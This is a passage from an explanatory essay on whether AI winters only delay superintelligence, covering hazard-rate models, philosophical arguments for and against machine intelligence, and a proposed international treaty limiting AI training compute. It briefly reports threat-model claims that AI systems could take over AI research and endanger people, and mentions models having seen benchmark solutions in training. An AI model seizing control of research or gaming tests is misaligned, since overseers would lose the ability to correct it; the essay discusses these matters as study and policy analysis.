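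Lack of money was only part of the reason for the freeze in computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. The 30 years include the boom of the 1980s, so the freeze was not itself a winter. The freeze fits Haigh's evidence that the number of people interested in AI grew quickly in the 1970s, because more researchers needed more machines.

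Moravec's best evidence is chess, where computer companies lent their fastest machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved until Deep Blue beat the world champion, doing work that would have required an ordinary computer with a speed of about 3 million MIPS.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether chess was typical. He pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they expected progress there to depend on computer speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and faster hardware might not help with such problems.

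Hanson also thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990, and he asked Moravec for evidence of the most computing power any of them had had. Moravec replied that a handful of AI laboratories had been given Connection Machines but hardly used them. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of adapting a robot program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

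Later events weaken Hanson's main objection. Language seemed to depend on knowledge more than almost any other problem, yet language models acquired much of that knowledge by learning from text with enormous amounts of computing. They also needed new ideas, including backpropagation and the transformer, so McCarthy was also partly right. Harpy's success is further evidence that ideas mattered, since AI researchers used computers of about the same speed throughout the 1970s.

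### What the winters cost

If hardware set the pace, lost funding caused little delay. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every *T* years, and a cut divides a laboratory's computer budget by *k*. The laboratory then has to wait

T × log₂(k)

years until it can afford the power it would otherwise have had. With a doubling time of 18 months, halving the budget causes a delay of a year and a half, and a 90 percent cut causes a delay of about five years. Even this delay disappears once the money returns, because the laboratory can buy the latest machines at once. The argument assumes that chips improve regardless of AI funding. That was largely true before the 2010s, when offices, scientists and video-game players were much more important customers.

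Hanson considered an extreme case of this reasoning. If any number of researchers could work together without getting in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

Moravec did not go that far. He did a simple calculation for 1,000 researchers with 100 MIPS each and a target of 100 million MIPS, his estimate for matching a human brain. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, each researcher would reach the target in year 20. If all the computers were divided among ten of them, those ten would reach it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in so short a time.

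If the pace of AI progress depends on new ideas, how much a winter delays it depends on whether a larger field can catch up later. Halving research for 12 years loses six years of work at the old rate. A field ten times its original size could do that work in about seven months, provided its members could divide it among themselves. Discoveries that build on one another are harder to speed up, since nobody can improve a method before it exists.

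Neglect may have delayed the neural network results of 1986 by up to 12 years, but a lack of cheap processors and labelled photographs also delayed AlexNet. Neural networks were already matching Microsoft's speech recogniser in 2009, so the breakthrough in images might have come around then with more people and money.

On this evidence, the winters probably delayed the advances of the 2010s by a few years rather than decades. The delay may have been even shorter if the slump of the 1990s freed researchers from an unproductive reliance on hand-written rules. It may also have been much longer, because nobody knows what the students who couldn't get funding would have discovered.

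## The argument that a stall delays superintelligence but does not prevent it

Money and interest returned to AI after every slump, and many writers expect the same after any future stall. On this view, a stall can change when superintelligence arrives but not whether it does. The full argument has six premises:

1. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nothing marks the human level as the highest a machine could reach.
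3. Most of the knowledge and hardware that researchers have built up survives a slump.
4. People go on having strong reasons to try again.
5. Several routes lead to the goal, so the failure of one method does not close the others.
6. Civilisation lasts long enough for one of the attempts to succeed.

Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 53 percent sure that all six are true. That figure slightly understates the chance of superintelligence, which could still arrive by a single route if that route worked.

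### Where the argument comes from

The writers usually cited for this argument say little about stalls. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British statistician I. J. Good described what would happen after a machine had far surpassed every human at intellectual work. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. He also claimed that human survival depended on building it early, which would be a strong reason to keep trying. But the explosion begins only once the machine exists, so his argument does not rule out a stall before then.

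In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the idea in three steps. He argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades of that, and superintelligence within further decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, a lack of motivation and active prevention.

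Under these definitions, an AI winter is a defeater for as long as it lasts, because capable researchers who leave the field for lack of funding have an ability they are not using. When researchers have money but lack a necessary idea, they do not yet have the ability, so the stall involves no defeater, though it counts against "before long". Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with long delays of either kind, and even with a defeater that never ends, so he did not claim that superintelligence is inevitable.

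A commentator for IEET, a technology think tank, heard Chalmers present the argument and complained that he refused to define his terms and qualified every step with "absent defeaters". Chalmers answers both complaints in the published paper, where he defines the terms and points out that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if "defeater" meant anything that prevents superintelligence. For example, if machines could not exceed human intelligence at all, one of his premises would be false, but this would not count as a defeater.

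Chalmers also acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He wrote that many of the failed predictions had been reasonable when people made them, so their failure should change what we believe. He still thought the evidence clearly favoured eventual success. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

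Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, gave failed forecasts less weight. His essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* argues that they are not a good reason to conclude that AI will never exist, and that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. The premise that there are several routes to superintelligence comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book by Brundage (2015), lists among the routes fast simulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and machines, and large networks of people and computers. Bostrom thought AI itself was the most plausible route.

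Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most confident version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", but don't commit to a date (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). They argue that companies are trying to build it and expect large profits, that AI systems could take over AI research, and that no law of physics keeps machine minds below biological ones.

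Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also want a treaty that would shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence, so they must think people could postpone it. The blog Astral Codex Ten's review of their book describes their institute's proposal as an immediate ban on research into more capable AI, which would restart only in some distant future when the situation looks more promising. On that description, even the ban would only delay superintelligence.

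### What brains prove

Chalmers gives two arguments that people can build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a system whose parts follow physical laws, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be an AI. This argument fails if something nonphysical affects what the brain does. He saw little evidence for that, but did not consider the question entirely settled. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

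Astral Codex Ten uses the same fact against supposed mathematical proofs that true intelligence is impossible. Anyone who offers such a proof has to explain why it does not also rule out human intelligence.

The existence of brains shows that intelligence is possible, but not that it is easy to produce. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10³⁰ of the planets where life begins, everyone who wonders how likely it was to evolve would live on a planet where it did. People therefore cannot infer from their own existence that evolution was likely to produce intelligence.

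Simulating evolution on a computer is also far out of reach. Suppose the world's animals have a total of 10²⁵ nerve cells at any one time, and simulating each cell takes 1,000 operations a second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then take 10³⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as developing immune systems, but nobody knows how much computation that would save.

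### Whether the human level is a ceiling

Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) likewise argues that physics allows arrangements of matter and energy far more intelligent than human brains. Machines also have some advantages that do not depend on cleverer design. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chip's switches work far faster than neurons fire, and that a program can copy itself in minutes.

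Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was not convinced. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI research could hit "a kind of wall" because problems become exponentially more complex, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. This might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than people. Computers might then become as clever as people and have quicker access to much more knowledge, but he considered this very different from superintelligence.

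Bengio offered this as a hypothesis. If he is right, machines could still outperform people by working faster and in larger numbers. Chalmers similarly argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. But speed alone might not amount to superintelligence, because it helps little with problems that involve a combinatorial explosion.

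Improvement could also run out gradually. In one of Chalmers's examples, a 10 percent gain in intelligence lets designers make the next generation only 5 percent better, followed by gains of 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 21 percent, however many generations follow. If every generation were instead 10 percent better than the last, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations.

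Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself, but he expected gains to grow instead. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing important. The comparison is weak evidence, because Turing also had training and colleagues that most people lack.

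### What survives a slump, and who would try again

AI's history offers mixed support for the premise that knowledge survives a stall. Useful knowledge can come out of a slump, as when work from Edinburgh's lean years influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. But most researchers can overlook a recorded method for years, as they did with Werbos's version of backpropagation. Practical skill is easier to lose than written knowledge because people have to teach it to their successors, as Digital Equipment found with XCON.

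Hardware can improve during a slump, creating an overhang of unused capacity that allows fast catch-up once work resumes. If research stopped for ten years while computing power per dollar doubled every two years, returning researchers could buy 32 times as much computing for the same money. If the doubling time rose to five years, they could buy only four times as much. AI is now a major source of demand for the most advanced chips, which it wasn't in the 1990s, so a slump in AI could slow hardware progress too.

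Profit and rivalry are the main reasons to expect people to try again. When Chalmers spoke to cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they discussed whether the American government might prevent human-level AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. One conversation is weak evidence about government policy, but Britain and the United States reacted to Japan's project in much this way.

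People can have a reason to build useful AI without having one to build superintelligence. After the expert-systems boom, companies kept the rules that saved them money and lost interest in the larger ambition. Chalmers himself thought a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was most likely to stop superintelligence, though he was not sure prevention could last indefinitely.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their online supplement that the public may become more alarmed, but they expect little to come of it because "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus replies that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own. He thinks visible harm, such as lost jobs or a bioterrorism incident, could lead governments to act before anyone builds superintelligence. If he is right, people's reasons to continue developing AI could weaken as it improves.

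### Several routes

Goertzel cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that long exponential growth consists of many S-shaped curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and another takes over. On this view, a stall would be the flat stretch at the top of one curve. AI's history partly fits this pattern, since hand-written rules levelled off and statistical methods and neural networks went further. But Kurzweil's view does not establish that another curve must begin, or how soon one would.

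Having several routes to superintelligence helps most when they can fail independently. Suppose there are three, each with a 50 percent chance of ever working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Now suppose that all three also depend on a shared requirement, such as affordable computing, which has a 20 percent chance of never being met. The chance of success falls to 70 percent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 80 percent.

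### The chance of never arriving

The six premises do not say how long success would take. A simple model makes the connection between a delay and a permanent stop clearer. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The chance that it never arrives is the product of the chances of failure in every year:

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

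If superintelligence has a steady 2 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it doesn't arrive within 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, leaving a 64 percent chance that it does. Over longer periods, the chance that it still hasn't arrived shrinks towards zero. The table compares this with three other patterns. All the rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
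|---|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| 2%, except for a 15-year winter at 0.5% | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| 2% in the first decade, then halved every decade | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 1/72 in the first year, then 1/73, 1/74 and so on | 41% | 58% | 100% |

The winter lowers the chance of superintelligence within 50 years by the same amount whenever it comes in that period. Fifteen years at 0.5 percent add about as much chance of success as four years at 2 percent, so the winter amounts to a delay of about 11 years. Neither this winter nor further ones like it would change whether superintelligence eventually arrives, because the hazard rate never falls below 0.5 percent.

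If the rate instead halves every decade, superintelligence never arrives in two out of three cases, and almost all of the chance that it does arrive falls in the first 50 years. The rate never collapses in a single year or reaches zero, so people living through the first decade of this decline could easily mistake it for an ordinary winter.

What matters is the sum of all the yearly rates. When *h* is small, 1 − h is close to e⁻ʰ, so the product is close to *e* raised to minus the sum. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of never arriving goes to zero. If the sum is finite, and no single year has a rate of 100 percent, some chance of never arriving remains. For the rate that halves every decade, the sum is

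10 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 + …) = 0.4

and e⁻⁰·⁴ is 0.67, which matches the 33 percent chance of arrival in the table.

The rate can therefore fall forever without making a stop permanent, provided it falls slowly enough. The last row of the table is an example. It uses the same reasoning as the earlier calculation about recoveries from winters. Someone who starts out considering every constant yearly chance equally likely, and then sees *n* years of failure, should put the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). Counting 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop to 2026 gives 1/72. The chance of no success in the next *T* years is then

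71 / (71 + T)

which does go to zero, but slowly. After 1,000 years it would still be about 7 percent. This calculation ignores everything except the number of years, including how capable today's systems are. It also assumes from the start that the goal is not impossible. Someone who gives impossibility a 10 percent chance can never be more than 90 percent confident of arrival without learning something new.

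### What failed forecasts rule out

Under this model, Good's forecast of better than even odds by 2000 requires a hazard rate of just over 2 percent a year from 1966. At that rate, there was still about a 30 percent chance that nobody would have built the machine by 2026. So although his date has passed, the wait so far is not strong evidence against the rate his forecast implied.

More confident forecasts do much worse. If Herbert Simon was 90 percent sure of his twenty-year forecast of 1960, he was implying a chance of success of almost 11 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of 66 years without success would be about one in 2,000. Decades of failure can therefore refute a high yearly chance, but they are only weak evidence against a low one. Chalmers's estimate of somewhat over one half before 2100 requires only about 0.8 percent a year. That gives a 21 percent chance within three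 decades, which fits his remark that he would be surprised to see it so soon.

Progress differs from a yearly lottery because researchers build on earlier discoveries. Suppose superintelligence requires five discoveries in a fixed order, and each has a 10 percent chance per year once the one before it is in place. The average wait is 50 years. A 15-year winter that cuts the yearly chance to 2.5 percent again adds about 11 years to that average. But if any of the five discoveries is impossible, superintelligence never arrives, with or without a winter.

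Astral Codex Ten considers a related objection, that danger from AI could be more than a century away. People might need many years to build machines smarter than humans, more years to spread them through the economy, and still more before the machines became more powerful than people. The blog replies that it is hard to choose probabilities that give the whole sequence less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of happening within a decade. Both the objection and the reply are about when the danger would arrive. Slow steps would delay it, but they would prevent it only if people could never complete one of them.

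### If civilisation might end first

The 100 percent figures in the table assume that people can go on trying forever. Chalmers could not exclude the possibility that a global war or a technological accident would stop all progress first. Suppose there is a yearly chance *c* that some event ends the search for good. When both rates are small and constant, the chance that superintelligence ever arrives is about

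h / (h + c)

If *h*, the annual chance of reaching superintelligence, is 2 percent and *c*, the annual chance of a catastrophe that prevents it, is 0.1 percent, the chance of ever reaching it is 95 percent. If a 15-year winter with *h* at 0.5 percent comes first, that chance falls to 94 percent. The delay lowers the chance slightly because it gives a catastrophe more time to happen first. If *h* stayed at 0.5 percent permanently, the chance would fall to 83 percent, and if it stayed at 0.01 percent, to 9 percent.

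The size of the hazard rate therefore matters even if the rate never declines. Without catastrophes, a steady rate of 0.01 percent a year makes arrival certain eventually. But the chance of arrival would take almost 7,000 years to reach 50 percent, which is longer than most people mean when they call a stall "only a delay".

### How little two recoveries prove

AI recovered from both of its past winters, and some people cite this as evidence that a stall would only delay superintelligence. Two recoveries are far too few to establish that AI will always recover. If each winter had only a 50 percent chance of ending in recovery, both would do so a quarter of the time. Even with a 22 percent chance, two recoveries in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time, the threshold researchers commonly use for rejecting a hypothesis. If only one of the two was a real winter, as Haigh maintains,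 the evidence is weaker still.

Counting each setback since 1966 separately does not solve the problem. Several had the same sponsor or belonged to the same slump, so they are not independent. Some, such as the collapse of the Lisp machine business, never ended in recovery.

The sample may also be biased, because people tend to call a slump a winter when the field later recovers. If ten technologies lose their funding and four recover, but historians write about "winters" only in those four, every winter they describe ends in recovery, although the true recovery rate is 40 percent.

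Bias of this kind can make the evidence worthless. Suppose AI's recovery rate after a stall is either 90 percent or 30 percent. The probability of two recoveries is then either 81 percent (0.9²) or 9 percent (0.3²), so seeing two would normally favour the higher rate by nine to one. But if people ask the question only in a world where AI recovered twice, they were certain to find two recoveries whichever rate is correct, and the evidence favours neither. The argument from evolution has the same weakness, since only intelligent beings can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve.

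People used the phrase "AI winter" before any recovery had come, which partly answers this objection. McDermott used it in 1984 for a collapse that had not happened yet, and his scenario contained no recovery. In 1990 a trade newsletter declared the winter over, but by Haigh's measures the slump lasted many more years. The bias could still affect who asks about winters now, because hardly anyone in 2026 would be studying how AI recovers if the field had dwindled to a few small laboratories in the 1990s.

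A fairer test would be to choose technologies when they slump, before anyone knows what will happen, and count how many come back. The results would probably be mixed. Electric cars largely disappeared in the first half of the twentieth century and returned to mass production in the twenty-first. Airships survived only in minor uses, and no airliner has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Researchers would have to decide which of these cases resemble AI, and that choice could determine the answer.

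The right test also depends on what is supposed to recover. Histories count AI as having recovered when any of its methods succeeds, even if the method that lost its funding never comes back. That standard would mislead an investor who owned a Lisp machine company in 1987. It is less of a problem for questions about superintelligence, where it doesn't matter which method succeeds.

Defenders of the argument can also give up the claim that AI always recovers and rely instead on physics and on people's reasons to keep trying. The past winters then serve only as examples of knowledge and interest surviving a slump. But two people could agree that brains are machines and that the human level is no ceiling, and still disagree about the hazard rate, which is the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. At 2 percent a year, it is almost certain to arrive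 within 1,000 years, while at 0.01 percent the chance is about 10 percent.

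## What could make a stop permanent

A stall is permanent only if the yearly chance of reaching superintelligence falls towards zero and stays there, or if something ends the research. Superintelligence might be impossible, or each step towards it might cost more than anyone will pay. Governments might ban the work, people might stop wanting it, or civilisation might collapse. A ban would last only as long as people enforced it, unlike a mathematical impossibility, which would be permanent.

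### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT and later at Berkeley, was the best-known early critic of AI. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he denied that intelligent behaviour consists of following rules, even unconscious ones. A skilled driver sees when to brake because she has a body, needs and years of experience on the road, not because she consults a list of facts about speed and distance. Anyone who wrote rules for this would also need rules for when each rule applied, and so on without end.

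The failures of expert systems and Cyc largely supported Dreyfus's argument. But that argument is mainly about systems built on written rules, which neural networks do not depend on. In a 1992 edition of his book, he treated neural networks as more promising than symbolic AI, though he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like a human brain, body and needs.

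Language models are evidence against Dreyfus's doubt that a machine could be intelligent without a body, because they learned to converse and translate without one. They also make mistakes that no person would make, as Dreyfus might have expected. Those mistakes matter less for superintelligence than for imitating people, because a machine can outperform people without thinking as they do. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion without playing as people do. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of 1965.

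### Gödel's theorem

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that a theorem in logic, published by Kurt Gödel in 1931, proves that minds are not machines. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of fixed starting assumptions and fixed rules for proving statements from them. For any system S that can prove a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in S." If S proved the sentence, S would have proved something false. So if S is free of contradictions, it cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true.

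Lucas reasoned that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic works like a formal system, so it can never produce its own Gödel sentence. A person can see that the sentence is true, and so can do something the machine can't. Adding the sentence to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because that creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He accepted that the brain is a physical system but thought consciousness depends on quantum processes that no computer can simulate. Like Lucas, he therefore rejected Chalmers's premise that a computer could reproduce what the brain does.

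The usual objection is that Gödel proved only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. A machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. This is a problem if the system is the person's own mind, because Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives Lucas's answer, that people make mistakes but correct their contradictions when they notice them, though this doesn't rule out contradictions nobody has noticed.

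The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a formal system equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley had already pointed out that people have similar blind spots. Lucas, for example, cannot consistently assert "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", although everyone else can see it is true.

Even if Lucas were right, superintelligence would still be possible. He wrote in 1990 that his argument made the mind better than a given machine in only one respect. A machine that could never assert its own Gödel sentence might still be far better than people at physics, medicine and most of mathematics. For the same reason, nobody can test his claim by measuring what AI systems do. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but solving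 those problems does not require a system to recognise its own Gödel sentence.

Penrose's physics would be a more serious barrier, since computers would lack something that brains use all the time, but there is little evidence for it. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the necessary quantum states would survive in a warm brain for less than a trillionth of a second, far too briefly to affect thought, though Penrose's supporters dispute Tegmark's figures. Even if Penrose is right, engineers might learn to build devices that use the same physics, as brains do.

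### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that the only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts their behavior. They say nobody can construct such a model because the brain is a complex system. Its parts change their functions, it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and small differences can have large effects.

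Such systems are also non-ergodic, which means that averages over many cases do not tell you what will happen in one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate this with a gamble. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average result is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so across a large crowd of players, the average holding grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds the average is about 130 times the starting amount, while the typical player has lost more than 99 percent.

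Machine learning relies on new cases resembling its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversation and social life keep changing in ways that past examples do not cover, so a system that does well on old data may still fail in new situations.

They accept that brains are physical but deny that people can obtain an adequate model of one. They reply to the argument from brain simulation that a computer could run the simulation only if somebody supplied the equations and the starting state. For a brain, they say, this means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody could ever measure.

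The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) objects that people do not have adequate models of complex systems either. Their best tools for coping with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If using these counts as intelligent, a machine doesn't need a perfect model to be intelligent, and if it doesn't count, people don't meet the standard either.

Jonathan Simon also distinguishes between copying a particular system and building another of the same kind. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. It may likewise be impossible to copy one person's brain exactly, which would matter to someone hoping to live on as a computer program, but building an intelligent machine does not require such a copy.

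Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which human drivers have never been. He adds that their book shows at most that human-level AI can't be built with the kinds of mathematics people know now. To show that it is impossible, they would have to prove that no other kind could work.

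These replies seem to undercut the claim of impossibility, but learning in a changing world is still difficult. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can respond suitably to new situations "without any preparation". But brains evolved over a long time and then learn for years, so they too depend on the past being some guide to the future.

Some of their forecasts can be tested. Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. In its press release for the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), the University at Buffalo said this would not happen by 2025 or ever. It was right about 2025. The evidence so far is less favorable to the book's claim that machines will not master human language. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted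 for five minutes with a person and a language model, then guessed which was the person. They picked one of the models tested as the person 73 percent of the time. Chatting for five minutes falls far short of mastering language, but the model had to handle conversations it had never seen.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that tests of AI are unreliable. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. When SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to limit such exposure, was released, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, compared with over 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap reflects harder problems, and that bad tests are not evidence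 that human-level AI is impossible.

Their clearest prediction is that machines will fail when testers keep supplying material that was not in the training data. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. They themselves note that scores on tests built to resist leaks are still improving, though by less. A machine that could use only memorised answers should make no progress on such tests.

### A proof that learning is intractable

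van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, start by granting that human thought is a form of computation. They deny that anyone can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. In their words, doing so is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that it is possible in principle but would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

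The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She needs to produce a program, within a fixed size limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and she does not have to succeed on every attempt.

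The obstacle she describes is a combinatorial explosion. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible situations, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A good learning method would have to generalise from a tiny fraction of them.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces questions with yes-or-no answers, and one of two things is true of it:

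- A small, fast program predicts every answer correctly.
- No small program does noticeably better than guessing.

The puzzle is to tell whether a source's answers can be predicted perfectly or no better than chance. Researchers had already proved this puzzle intractable. Suppose an imaginary researcher, Dr Ingenia, had a fast learning method. She could train a program on some of the source's answers and test it on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if it didn't, no perfect predictor would exist. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the method cannot exist.

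Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the proof's logic but argues that it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. To solve the puzzle, the learning method has to work on any source the puzzle might use, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour.

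Human behaviour is much more regular than an arbitrary source. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess, so a learning method can ignore most conceivable sequences of moves. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human-like AI" with "image recognition" in the proof would appear to show that nobody could train a network to label the photographs that AlexNet labelled in 2012. The altered proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

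Some sources are impossible to learn from, such as the output of a secure code whose key is secret. A defender of the proof might say that human behaviour includes such cases, because people can carry out complicated procedures. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that a record of their steps would make the procedure easier to learn. For many procedures, a written program already exists and could be part of the training data.

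To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, even given the assumptions built into each learning method. Convolutional networks, for example, have built-in assumptions that suit images. Perhaps nobody will find assumptions that suit human behaviour as well, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that this is impossible. He does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is achievable.

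van Rooij and colleagues predict that any systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail even Dr Ingenia's low standard. Language models seem to meet that standard for at least one kind of behaviour, since they guess the next word in unfamiliar human writing far more often than chance. The theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no single test can refute it. For the same reason, it does not say how capable a system of any particular size could be.

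Superintelligence also does not have to resemble human behaviour. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person without studying human games, so even a sound proof about learning from human examples would not rule out other methods.

### When each advance costs more

Progress could also become too expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb treated growth as a product of two quantities:

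growth rate = research effort × research productivity

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end, maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort as at the beginning. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double just as often to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

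These findings imply that progress slows if effort stops rising, but not that it ends. An 18-fold increase in research effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed the same and the first doubling had taken 2 years, the tenth would have taken 7 and the twentieth 28. All twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, would have taken about 205 years instead of 40. Progress would still reach any given level eventually.

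AI progress stops completely only if it reaches a ceiling on what is possible, such as the wall Bengio suggested, or if people decide to stop paying for it. Suppose the first step costs $1 billion, each later step costs 15 percent more than the one before, and every step earns $10 billion. The eighteenth step would be the first to lose money, and a company interested only in profit would not take it.

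A stop of this kind is easier to reverse than one caused by a physical limit. Governments might pay for steps that companies would not, and a richer world could afford more of them. If AI systems can do part of the research, research effort can also grow without more people. But none of this is certain to happen before investors lose patience.

### A ban with no end date

Governments could stop AI research even if superintelligence were possible and affordable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty for this purpose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky and Soares also belong to. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system:

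| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing systems. Inspectors would track AI chips, and anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research on more capable general-purpose AI. Coalition members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and with stronger measures if those failed.

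Scher and colleagues want their treaty's ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Their possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Like the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, this one would become permanent only if nobody ever met the conditions or if governments kept it anyway.

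For a ban to last that long, several things would have to remain true:

- **The major powers would have to keep enforcing it.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without restraining other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.
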